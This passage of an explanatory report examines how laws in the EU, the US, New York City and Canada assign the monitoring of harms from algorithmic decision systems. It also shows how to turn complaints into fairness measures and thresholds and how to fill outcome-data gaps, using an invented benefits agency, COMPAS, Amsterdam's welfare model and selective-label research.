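- which groups the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The Article 27 assessment comes closer than Article 72 to a list of harms to monitor. The deployer must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment if it considers that something has changed. But Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult the groups it names, measure whether the predicted harms occur, or state how much harm would be too much. The 2026 amendment lets the deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work but may encourage the deployer to treat harm mainly as a privacy matter.

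A deployer also needs to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion. The amending regulation now lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data, share it with nobody, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These safeguards protect people from misuse of their data, but the ban on sharing makes it harder for an independent body to check the deployer's figures. Under the regulation, permission to use sensitive data does not create a duty to look for bias.

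### What an affected person can start

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the regulator under Article 85. The regulator must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures, but the article does not require the regulator to open an inquiry. The European Commission's *Recital 170* notes that other remedies, such as going to court, remain available.

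Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system with a listed use other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant at the invented agency could learn from the explanation that a score had prompted the investigation, and that there was therefore a system to complain about, but not how group A fares compared with everyone else.

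An equality body may be better able to find out. The amended Act lets these bodies obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. A person who suspects discrimination could therefore complain to both the equality body and the market surveillance authority.

### United States federal agencies

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget directs how federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), took effect on 3 April 2025 and replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. M-25-21 does not bind companies, states or cities, so it would not cover a US city's benefits agency.

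The strictest rules concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must look for adverse effects, including breaches of privacy and civil rights law, through testing and periodic human review where feasible. When appropriate, it must offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and it must also accept public feedback.

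Agencies had a year to document these practices or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but must report the waiver to OMB and reconsider it every year. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt.

After the deadline passed in April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from active use. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory listed the monitoring protocols and independent review as incomplete. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither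 replied nor posted an updated inventory.

Some agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management tool was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two general-purpose office assistants. These changes may well be correct, since a records tool is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. But in each case, the agency running the system made the decision that removed its own duty to monitor it. An earlier FedScoop report on agencies' 2025 compliance plans found that agencies differed in how thoroughly they decided which uses were high-impact.

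The 2026 findings are based on inventories and spokespeople's statements, so they show which agencies completed the paperwork, but not whether the Department of Veterans Affairs' monitoring would catch a harm or whether the departments that published nothing were monitoring at all.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Under Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and doctors may also report.

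Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The rule defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A model that misses more tumours in one group of patients may still meet its specifications if they specify only overall accuracy. A hospital can't report an injury that nobody connects to the software. If the software misses a tumour and the patient falls ill a year later, the doctor may never suspect the software.

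The FDA can order further surveillance of certain devices, but it has no general rule that every manufacturer must track an AI device's accuracy after sale. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of these devices in real use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, including some hospital prediction tools, from the device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

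The FDA has more influence over software updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer proposes the criteria, but the FDA can reject them before the updated product is used on patients.

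### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

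The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The prescribed measure can also make a harm look small. In the invented benefits example, staff leave 85% of group A uninvestigated, against 91.25% of everyone else. If these percentages are used as the selection rates, the impact ratio is 0.93, well above the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Yet group A's rate of needless delay is about twice everyone else's.

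*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers covered by the law and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because an employer that judges that its software does not "substantially assist" decisions does not have to publish either. An outsider can't tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the rules.

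In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence that the law was working.

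### Canada's scoring of risk before launch

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and gives them less discretion over how strict their safeguards are. Before launching a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions, a department must complete a standard questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The questionnaire scores the system's risk, deducts points if the department has enough protections in place, and assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including outside peer review and, at the top two levels, a human making the final decision.

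The department must publish the assessment, monitor outcomes on a schedule to guard against unintended results, and tell people how to challenge a decision. The Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, wrote the questions and the scoring, so a department can't simply declare that a risky system needs few safeguards. But the department answers the questions itself, and the score reflects expected impact, not measured harm. Under the directive, each department decides which unintended results to look for and how many are acceptable.

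### Who ends up choosing the criteria

| Regime | Who must monitor | What they watch | Who receives the results | Can an affected person trigger an inquiry? | Who chooses the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Compliance, operation and serious incidents | National regulators | They can complain, but the regulator need not investigate | Mainly the provider; the deployer in its impact assessment |
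| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Adverse effects of high-impact AI | OMB, and the public in part | They can appeal their own case, when appropriate | The agency |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers; hospitals also report | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | The FDA; some hospital reports go only to the manufacturer | They can report, but the FDA decides whether to act | The FDA defines reportable events; the manufacturer proposes performance limits |
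| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers, through an auditor | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The public | They can complain to the city | The city sets the measure; nobody sets a limit |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Unintended outcomes | The public receives the impact assessment | They can challenge their own decision | The Treasury Board sets safeguards; the department sets outcome criteria |

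These laws are criticised mainly because they mostly leave the monitoring criteria to the organisation being monitored. Often that organisation also decides whether the law applies to it. US agencies classify their own systems, and New York employers judge how much their software influences a decision. Under the AI Act, a provider can conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, although it must document its reasons and register the system.

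There is a good case for some of this freedom. According to the amending regulation, dropping the binding template lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. A rule written for sepsis alerts would make little sense for benefit claims, and even hospitals using the same sepsis model need different alert thresholds. Detailed rules also cost small providers more relative to their size. Fixing a measure in law is risky too. Under Local Law 144, an employer can calculate exactly what the city requires and still miss the harm that matters.

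These reasons support letting organisations propose their own measures more strongly than they support letting them set their own limits on harm in private, or change those limits after seeing the results. A law could require an organisation to state the unacceptable level of harm before launch, publish it and get someone else's agreement, without specifying the measure. The FDA's change control plans already require outside approval, but they cover only planned updates.

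EU member states may be able to require more than the AI Act does, without any amendment to it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that they may add to the duties Article 27 places on public bodies, but not to the duties on providers, which are the same throughout the EU. If that reading is right, a member state could require its benefits agencies to agree with applicants' representatives on a limit to needless delays, but it could not require the software's provider to do so.

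## Turning concerns into measures and alarm thresholds

Suppose an applicant to the invented benefits agency complains that "people like me are always checked". Before monitoring this, someone has to decide who "people like me" are, what counts as a check, and how much checking is too much. Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, set child protection agencies a similar task before they build a predictive tool. They warn against defining an event too broadly, too vaguely (helping staff "do a better job"), or in a way that can't be measured, such as by the dates on notes filed in a binder.

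### From a complaint to a written criterion

| Part | Question to answer | Invented agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happens to the person? | Staff investigate, find nothing wrong and pay late |
| Population | Who could it happen to? | Everyone who applies |
| Groups | Whose rates will the agency calculate? | Group A and everyone else |
| Comparison | What will it set them against? | Group A's rate divided by everyone else's |
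| Period | Over what time? | The past 12 months, recalculated each quarter |
| Threshold | What result calls for action? | A ratio above 1.25 |
| Response | Who must do what, and by when? | The head of service opens a review within ten working days |

Defining the event comes first because the later steps depend on it. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) similarly has readers work out which groups a system might harm, and how, before they choose a measure.

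The person who complained should check the draft measure, because "always" in the complaint may mean that staff investigate the same people year after year. The event to count would then be a second investigation within, say, two years of being cleared, which a yearly rate would miss.

The threshold in the table is an alarm, separate from the limit on harm that the agency and its panel of applicants have to agree on. Group A makes up a fifth of applicants, so a ratio of 1.25 compared with everyone else equals a relative risk of about 1.19 compared with all applicants. The alarm would prompt a review just before the harm reached the panel's proposed limit of 1.2.

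### What the main measures count

Most measures combine four counts of applicants. False positives (FP) are applicants whom staff investigated and cleared, and false negatives (FN) are those who had a problem that nobody investigated. True positives (TP) are those whose problem an investigation confirmed, and true negatives (TN) are those who had no problem and were not investigated. The total number of applicants is n.

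| Measure | Formula | Group A | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 15% | 8.75% | 1.71 |
| Wrongful investigations per applicant | FP / n | 11.25% | 5.69% | 1.98 |
| Share of investigated people later cleared (false discovery rate) | FP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 65% | 1.15 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | At least 11.7% | At least 5.9% | Unknown |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
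| Days of needless delay per applicant | Total days / n | 6.75 | 2.28 | 2.97 |

A "wrongful" investigation here is one that finds nothing, even if staff had good reason to start it. The agency can't calculate the two error rates exactly because it can't count its false negatives.

The last row measures duration, assuming that cleared applicants wait an average of 60 days in group A and 40 elsewhere. Group A's disadvantage then grows from about 2:1 to about 3:1, because its members face more needless investigations and these last longer on average. An agency could measure severity in the same way, for example by counting only the delays that led to a missed rent payment.

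To check calibration, the agency needs the scores as well as the counts, and it has to check each group separately. Suppose the invented system gave investigated applicants an average score of 32%, both in group A and among the other applicants. Staff confirmed problems in 32% of all investigations, which matches the average score, but the rate was 25% in group A and 35% among the others. The scores were therefore too high for group A and too low for the others.

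Written criteria should describe the event in words, because "positive" can mean opposite things in different systems. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines systems that warn colleges about students at risk of failing. In these systems, a positive prediction means the student is expected to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the advisers never see.

Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on how the decision affects people. In *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani suggest concentrating on false positives when a decision punishes people and on false negatives when it helps them. Some decisions, such as whether to open a child protection investigation, can do both.

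Programmes that can help only a few of the people in need require a different measure. In *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a free toolkit for checking such measures, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues audited a model that chose 150 people out of about 400,000 for support to keep them out of jail. They compared false omission rates, FN / (FN + TN), the share of unselected people who turned out to need help. The rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. But when a programme reaches so few of those in need, this rate is almost the same as the group's overall level of need, whichever people the model picks. For such programmes, Rodolfa and two colleagues, who all helped create the toolkit, recommend recall, TP / (TP + FN), the share of people in need whom the programme reaches.

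### When one measure raises the alarm and another does not

The invented agency sets its alarm at a ratio of 1.25, so whether it finds a harm depends on which measure it uses. The share of investigated people who are later cleared gives a ratio of 1.15, which doesn't trigger the alarm. Wrongful investigations per applicant give a ratio of 1.98, which does, and the head of service has to open a review. Both measures use the same 900 people in group A.

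The first measure leaves out how many people staff investigate. If they investigated twice as many people in group A and still cleared 75%, the ratio would stay at 1.15 while the number of people needlessly delayed doubled to 1,800. Wrongful investigations per applicant is a much closer measure of what the applicant complained about, which was being checked.

Even the wording of a measure can matter. Instead of the share cleared, the agency could track the share in which staff confirmed a problem, which is 25% in group A and 35% elsewhere, a ratio of 0.71. Saleiro and colleagues give 0.8 to 1.25 as an example of an acceptable band. The ratio for the share cleared, 1.15, falls inside that band, but 0.71 falls outside it. Both ratios describe the same facts, so the criterion must state which share to divide by which.

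Amsterdam faced the same choice with real applicants. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
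| Wrongful flags per applicant | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| Share of flagged people wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse than Dutch applicants on three measures and better on one. The city chose wrongful flags per applicant as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. It argued that the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged reflects the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

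### Why the measures cannot all be equal

If groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who actually have the problem, it is usually mathematically impossible to avoid the choice by equalising every measure.

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in the first and 400 in the second have a real problem. In both groups, the system catches half of the problems, and half of the people it flags have none. In the first group it flags 100 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so the false positive rate is 12.5% (100 of the 800 people without a problem). In the second it flags 200 correctly and 200 wrongly, so the rate is 33.3% (200 of 600). Because problems are more common in the second group, the false positive rates must differ when the false negative and false discovery rates are each the same in both groups, as they are here.

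In general, if p is the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and FDR the false discovery rate:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

If p differs between groups, at least one of the other quantities must differ too, unless the system makes no false positives or catches no problems. Saleiro and colleagues summarise related results by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova, which show that when base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates unless it predicts perfectly.

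Wrongful investigations per applicant and the false positive rate cannot both be equal across groups if p differs between the groups, because the first equals the second multiplied by (1 − p). Rodolfa and colleagues give an extreme example in which 1% of each group is wrongly jailed, but an innocent person's chance of being jailed is 100% in one group and 1.1% in the other.

Lighthouse Reports goes further and writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. That overstates the mathematics, which rules out exact equality on every measure but allows a more accurate system to narrow several gaps at once. The gaps caused by small differences in base rates may also fall within a tolerance. With base rates of 5% and 6%, and the other two rates equal, the false positive rates differ by a factor of 1.21, below an alarm threshold of 1.25.

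### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the tool's scores with what defendants did over the next two years. Predictions of reoffending were correct about as often for black defendants (63%) as for white defendants (59%). But among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

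Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white defendants. ProPublica, the news organisation that had published the analysis, answered that this was the view of the judges who used the scores, and that defendants wrongly classed as future criminals would see it very differently. The two sides were using different measures, and the tool could not satisfy both. Because recorded reoffending was more common among black defendants, each prediction could not be similarly accurate for both groups while false positive and false negative rates were also equal.

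The data also contained a processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the error changes how often predictions proved right, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that the complaint was about.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) raises a philosophical objection that is harder to answer. It argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair, because they can arise from differences in base rates alone, and it isn't clear why they should matter more than unequal false negative rates. If every such gap counts as "bias", almost every predictive process is biased and the word is uninformative. The paper would reserve it for miscalibrated scores and inappropriate cut-offs.

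This is a good reason not to treat a gap as proof of discrimination, but a weaker reason not to use one as an alarm. A needless delay harms an applicant just as much whether a miscalibrated score or a difference in base rates caused it, and reviewers can look for the cause after the alarm.

### What people without technical training choose

The studies so far suggest that lay people can write criteria if they have time and help. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) worked with 18 people in Glasgow who had no AI training, using a simple credit-rating model. The model was trained on 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, such as savings, age and job, and was right 76% of the time.

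Each session lasted about 95 minutes. Participants looked at the features and example cases, then described in their own words what fairness meant to them. Only afterwards did the researchers explain eight standard measures, to show how someone might put such an idea into numbers. Participants then built their criteria in a prototype with four modules, where they could:

- apply a standard measure to groups they had defined
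- combine several measures
- build a new formula from predictions, actual outcomes and features
- set rules for which features the model may use and how much weight each may have

If participants couldn't express an idea in the prototype, they explained or sketched it, and a researcher programmed it on the spot. Participants could then see whether the model passed.

Participants produced 47 criteria, between one and five each. Fifteen used a standard measure unchanged, eight combined more than one measure, and six used new formulas. The largest group, 18 criteria from 12 participants, concerned how the model reached its decisions, and ten of these banned certain features from training. Only two of the 15 criteria that used a standard measure concerned age or gender. One participant wanted unskilled workers who were good credit risks to have the same chance of a good rating as people in other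 jobs.

Banning a feature may not stop a model from discriminating on it. City of Amsterdam gives the example of a school admissions model that keeps rejecting foreign applicants after its developers remove nationality from its inputs, because postcode serves as a substitute. If the school also stopped recording nationality, the problem would be harder to detect.

The participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test of the concepts. They rated the mental demand at almost 12 out of 21, but the overall workload at 7, a figure that includes physical demand, which is naturally low at a desk. The sample was small, 11 of the 18 participants had a master's degree, and nobody's own loan was at stake. The four types of criteria also cover only predictions and features, not the effect of a refusal on a household. An agency that uses this method should therefore start with what happened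 to people, before it shows them any features.

Groups then have to reconcile their choices. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), an earlier study of credit rating, 18 lay people chose measures individually and then negotiated in three teams of six. They usually compromised by combining measures. This includes everyone's concerns, but if a model must pass every test, the team may have set a criterion that only a perfect model can meet.

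A dashboard alone is a poor substitute for these sessions. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers an online tool showing four fairness measures for a job-matching system. After a short tutorial, 42 of the 70 correctly named the worst-off group for a characteristic they had chosen. Yet the median score on a test of understanding was only 43%, barely higher than before the tasks. People who felt they understood the tool tended to be familiar with such measures already, and they often overestimated what they knew.

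Verheyden and colleagues sensibly recommend building short comprehension questions into such tools. They also suggest giving more weight to people who understand the measures better, but this risks reducing the influence of applicants with the least schooling, who may suffer the most harm. The agency could instead use wrong answers to decide what its adviser needs to explain again.

### Setting the level

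The band from 0.8 to 1.25 comes from the "80% rule" for selection rates in employment. It is easy to adopt because software already offers it, but the rule gives no basis for deciding how many needless delays a benefits agency should tolerate.

Panel members can judge a threshold more easily when it is expressed as a number of people. If group A had the same rate of wrongful investigations as everyone else, 455 of its members would face one each year. At a ratio of 1.25, 569 would. An alarm set at 1.25 therefore allows up to 114 extra people a year to be harmed before anyone has to act. The actual excess is 445 people a year.

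Lay people tend to set strict thresholds. Most of the Glasgow participants' thresholds allowed a deviation of no more than 20% from the ideal result, and *I think this is fair* (2025) also found that thresholds were strict but varied from person to person. Two Glasgow participants rejected a single cut-off and set several levels. The invented agency could do the same by starting a review at 1.25 and pausing investigations of group A at 2.

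A ratio should be paired with an absolute limit, because the ratio would not change if wrongful investigations doubled in both groups. A ratio can also make a small difference look large, since rates of 0.2% and 0.1% differ by a factor of two but by only one person in a thousand. For a rare and serious harm, such as an eviction after a wrongly stopped payment, a single case may be enough to start a review. With small groups, chance alone can push a ratio past its threshold, so the threshold also needs a statistical test.

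### Choosing groups and comparisons

Saleiro and colleagues let users compare each group with the largest one, the one with the lowest rate, or a historically favoured one. Relative risk instead compares each group with the whole population, which caps the measure for large groups. A group that makes up half of all applicants can never have a relative risk above 2, even if it suffers all of the harm.

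A deployer can also compare the model's decisions with those staff made before it. Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, while the original model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model then completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. A deployer that wants this comparison has to plan for it before the switch.

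Legally protected characteristics are only a starting point for choosing which groups to monitor. Amsterdam didn't check whether its model treated applicants with children differently. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged and that the gap grew after the city adjusted the model to treat nationalities more equally.

Harm can also fall on a combination of characteristics. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each of four invented groups, and staff wrongly investigate these numbers:

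| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Non-migrants | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Women and men have the same rate, and so do migrants and non-migrants, but the rate for migrant women is twice that for migrant men. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials about this. He added that even if they fixed the model for migrant women, it might still be unfair to those in certain postcodes.

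Nobody can rule out harm in every combination of characteristics, but the search can be systematic. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and two disability categories already make 120 subgroups, and with so many comparisons some will look bad by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes a method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags, even when subgroups overlap. The paper suggests finding subgroups nobody has thought of by splitting the records in two, using an algorithm to search one half for suspicious subgroups, and testing those on the other half.

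The dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues built hides results for very small groups and displays "not enough data" instead. This protects privacy and avoids false conclusions, but it could also hide a serious harm, so the agency should follow up with these groups through interviews or case reviews.

### Harms that resist counting

The City of Amsterdam lists six types of harm, including stereotyping and procedural harm, and notes that most fairness research covers only two. A rate of wrongful flags doesn't measure what an investigation involves for the people flagged. In the city's welfare investigations, investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that when investigators find nothing, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

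An agency cannot measure fear or humiliation from administrative records, but it can count the events that tend to cause them. It could record how many people were cleared after an unannounced home visit. It could also survey a random sample of cleared applicants, asking whether they felt accused and whether they would apply again. Survey answers are less precise than payment dates. People who fear the agency may also not reply, so the survey needs to come from someone they trust.

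The invented agency can detect that people have stopped applying only by comparing them with others. It could check how many applicants it investigated and cleared apply again when they next qualify, compared with similar people it never investigated. It could also compare applications from each neighbourhood with an estimate of how many residents are eligible. Neither figure would prove that the system deterred people from applying, since some will have found work or moved, but a sudden fall in one group would justify asking why.

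Some harms will have no usable numerical measure. The agency should keep them on its list and assign each one a response, such as a yearly discussion with applicants. Otherwise, the harms that are easiest to count will get all the attention.

### How a poor criterion shows itself

A criterion may be failing if its result improves while nobody is better off. In the invented example, the agency could bring the ratio of wrongful investigations down to 1 by wrongly investigating 3,600 people outside group A instead of 1,820. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) used real data to test techniques for making models fairer, and found that some narrowed the gap in false negative rates partly by raising the rate for one or both groups. It concludes that group fairness measures are "indifferent to how disparity is reduced". Publishing each group's rate next to the ratio would show whether the ratio improved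 because a group's rate got worse.

Harm may also move between groups or between types of error. *Fairness Theatre* judges each technique by how it redistributes errors, to see whether a gain is real or only changes which students bear the mistakes. When Amsterdam piloted its adjusted model on live applications in 2023, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city's measure detected this reversal, and the city ended the pilot. The measure would not have detected the growing gap for parents, because parents were not on the list of groups to check.

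Definitions can also loosen. If the hypothetical agency's staff began to record trivial errors, such as a missing middle name, as confirmed problems, the recorded number of wrongful investigations would fall even though applicants waited just as long. Having someone outside the team read a sample of case files would reveal the change.

An alarm that sounds constantly may have a criterion that combines incompatible measures. If complaints accumulate without setting off the alarm, it may be measuring the wrong event. The simplest check is to take a case that everyone agrees was harmful and see whether a few hundred more like it would set off the alarm.

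## Getting outcome data and filling its gaps

Every measure in a monitoring criterion depends on outcome data, but a deployer's own records can be misleading because the system influences which outcomes get recorded, and sometimes the outcomes themselves. The remedies take money and staff time, and some require investigating people who have given no reason for suspicion.

### Outcomes nobody sees

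A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It lends to 600 people in each, and 540 of them repay, so its records show no difference between the groups. But if 280 of the 400 people it rejected in the first group would have repaid, and only 80 of the 400 in the second, it has refused 3.5 times as many reliable borrowers in the first group.

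*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this point about any fairness measure that uses only accepted applicants' outcomes. It also distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist. Someone can still check whether an application to the invented benefits agency contained an error, but a loan that the bank never made has no repayment record.

Retraining the model on such records can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example that translates easily into lending. Suppose 900 tenants and 100 homeowners apply for loans, and all of them would repay. A lender whose model scores homeowners slightly higher lends only to them. They all repay, so retraining increases their advantage. Because the model has a single weight, each increase in homeowners' scores also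 lowers tenants' scores. Training on data from all 1,000 applicants would have removed the homeowners' advantage. Real models are more flexible, but they also learn nothing directly about people they always reject.

Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes from similar people whose outcomes are on record, but only if the records contain whatever the decision-maker acted on. If a judge noticed something in court that never reached the file, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for some measures. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead used differences between decision-makers in a 2017 paper on selective labels. If cases go to judges more or less at random, the outcomes of people a lenient judge releases show what would have happened to some of those a strict judge detains. This method doesn't work where one cut-off score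 decides every case.

Valdrighi and colleagues use a range of possible repayment rates from the start. They assume that similar applicants repay at similar rates, and train the model against the worst case within the range. In a simulated lending market, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about eight percentage points, and the model performed nearly as well as one trained on everyone's outcomes. The method needs to know how quickly repayment rates change from one kind of applicant to another, which can't be learned from accepted applicants alone. In the main experiments, the researchers treated this figure as known. In another, they estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

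### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to check some of the people the system passed over, chosen by lot. The invented benefits agency leaves 36,000 of its 40,000 applications uninvestigated. Suppose it draws 400 of these at random, checks them as thoroughly as any other case, and finds problems in 8. That is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 samples.)

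Scaled up, 2% means about 720 missed problems a year, though the true number could plausibly be from about 300 to 1,400. Investigations confirmed another 1,280. The false negative rate, which the agency could not calculate before, is therefore about 36%, and probably between 20% and 50%.

The audit would provide much less information about group A, because only about 76 of the 400 applications would come from it. Even if none of the 76 had a problem, the true rate in group A could be nearly 5%. To compare groups, the agency would have to draw a larger share of the sample from group A and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate. This would add checks on applicants in group A, whom the agency already checks most.

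*Hidden Tails* (2026) describes a method for deciding where extra checks are worth the money. The method calculates the range of serious risks consistent with the available outcomes, then ranks further outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. An agency that uses such a ranking should still give every application some known chance of selection, because if it checks only where it expects to learn most, it will again have no data on everyone else.

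Audits also take staff away from other work. If the invented agency kept its total at 4,000 investigations, the 400 random checks would replace investigations of the 400 flagged cases with the lowest scores. If investigating those cases would have found 80 confirmed problems, the agency would detect 72 fewer problems with the audit, because the random checks find 8.

Hospitals may soon need audits of this kind. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting software report normal X-rays with no human reader, which UK law currently forbids. This would remove the usual check for mistakes, which is to compare the software's report with a radiologist's. They propose that radiologists read a random selection of the images the software called normal, because staff incident reports would probably miss most errors.

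Rereading an existing image causes the patient no delay and no extra radiation, but it takes radiologists' time, and the UK is already about 30% short of radiologists. If one "normal" image in 500 contained a missed finding, rereading 400 would turn up fewer than one missed finding on average, so a useful audit would need to cover thousands of images. It would still miss any tumour that the radiologist also overlooked.

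### When experts have to estimate the outcome

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing the relevant outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient they expect not to recover. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether continued treatment would have led to recovery. If the training data counts these deaths as proof that recovery was impossible, the model will largely predict when doctors stop treatment.

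In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients at one US centre, of whom 1,431 had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four specialists from a group of 38 reviewed each of these cases and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, but all of them did in only 15.9%. The specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours.

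Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used those estimates to test prediction models on nearly the same patients (*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*). Two models had almost identical AUCs, 0.882 and 0.884, on patients whose outcome was known. On patients whose outcome was unknown, the first model's predicted chance of recovery differed from the specialists' average estimate by 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

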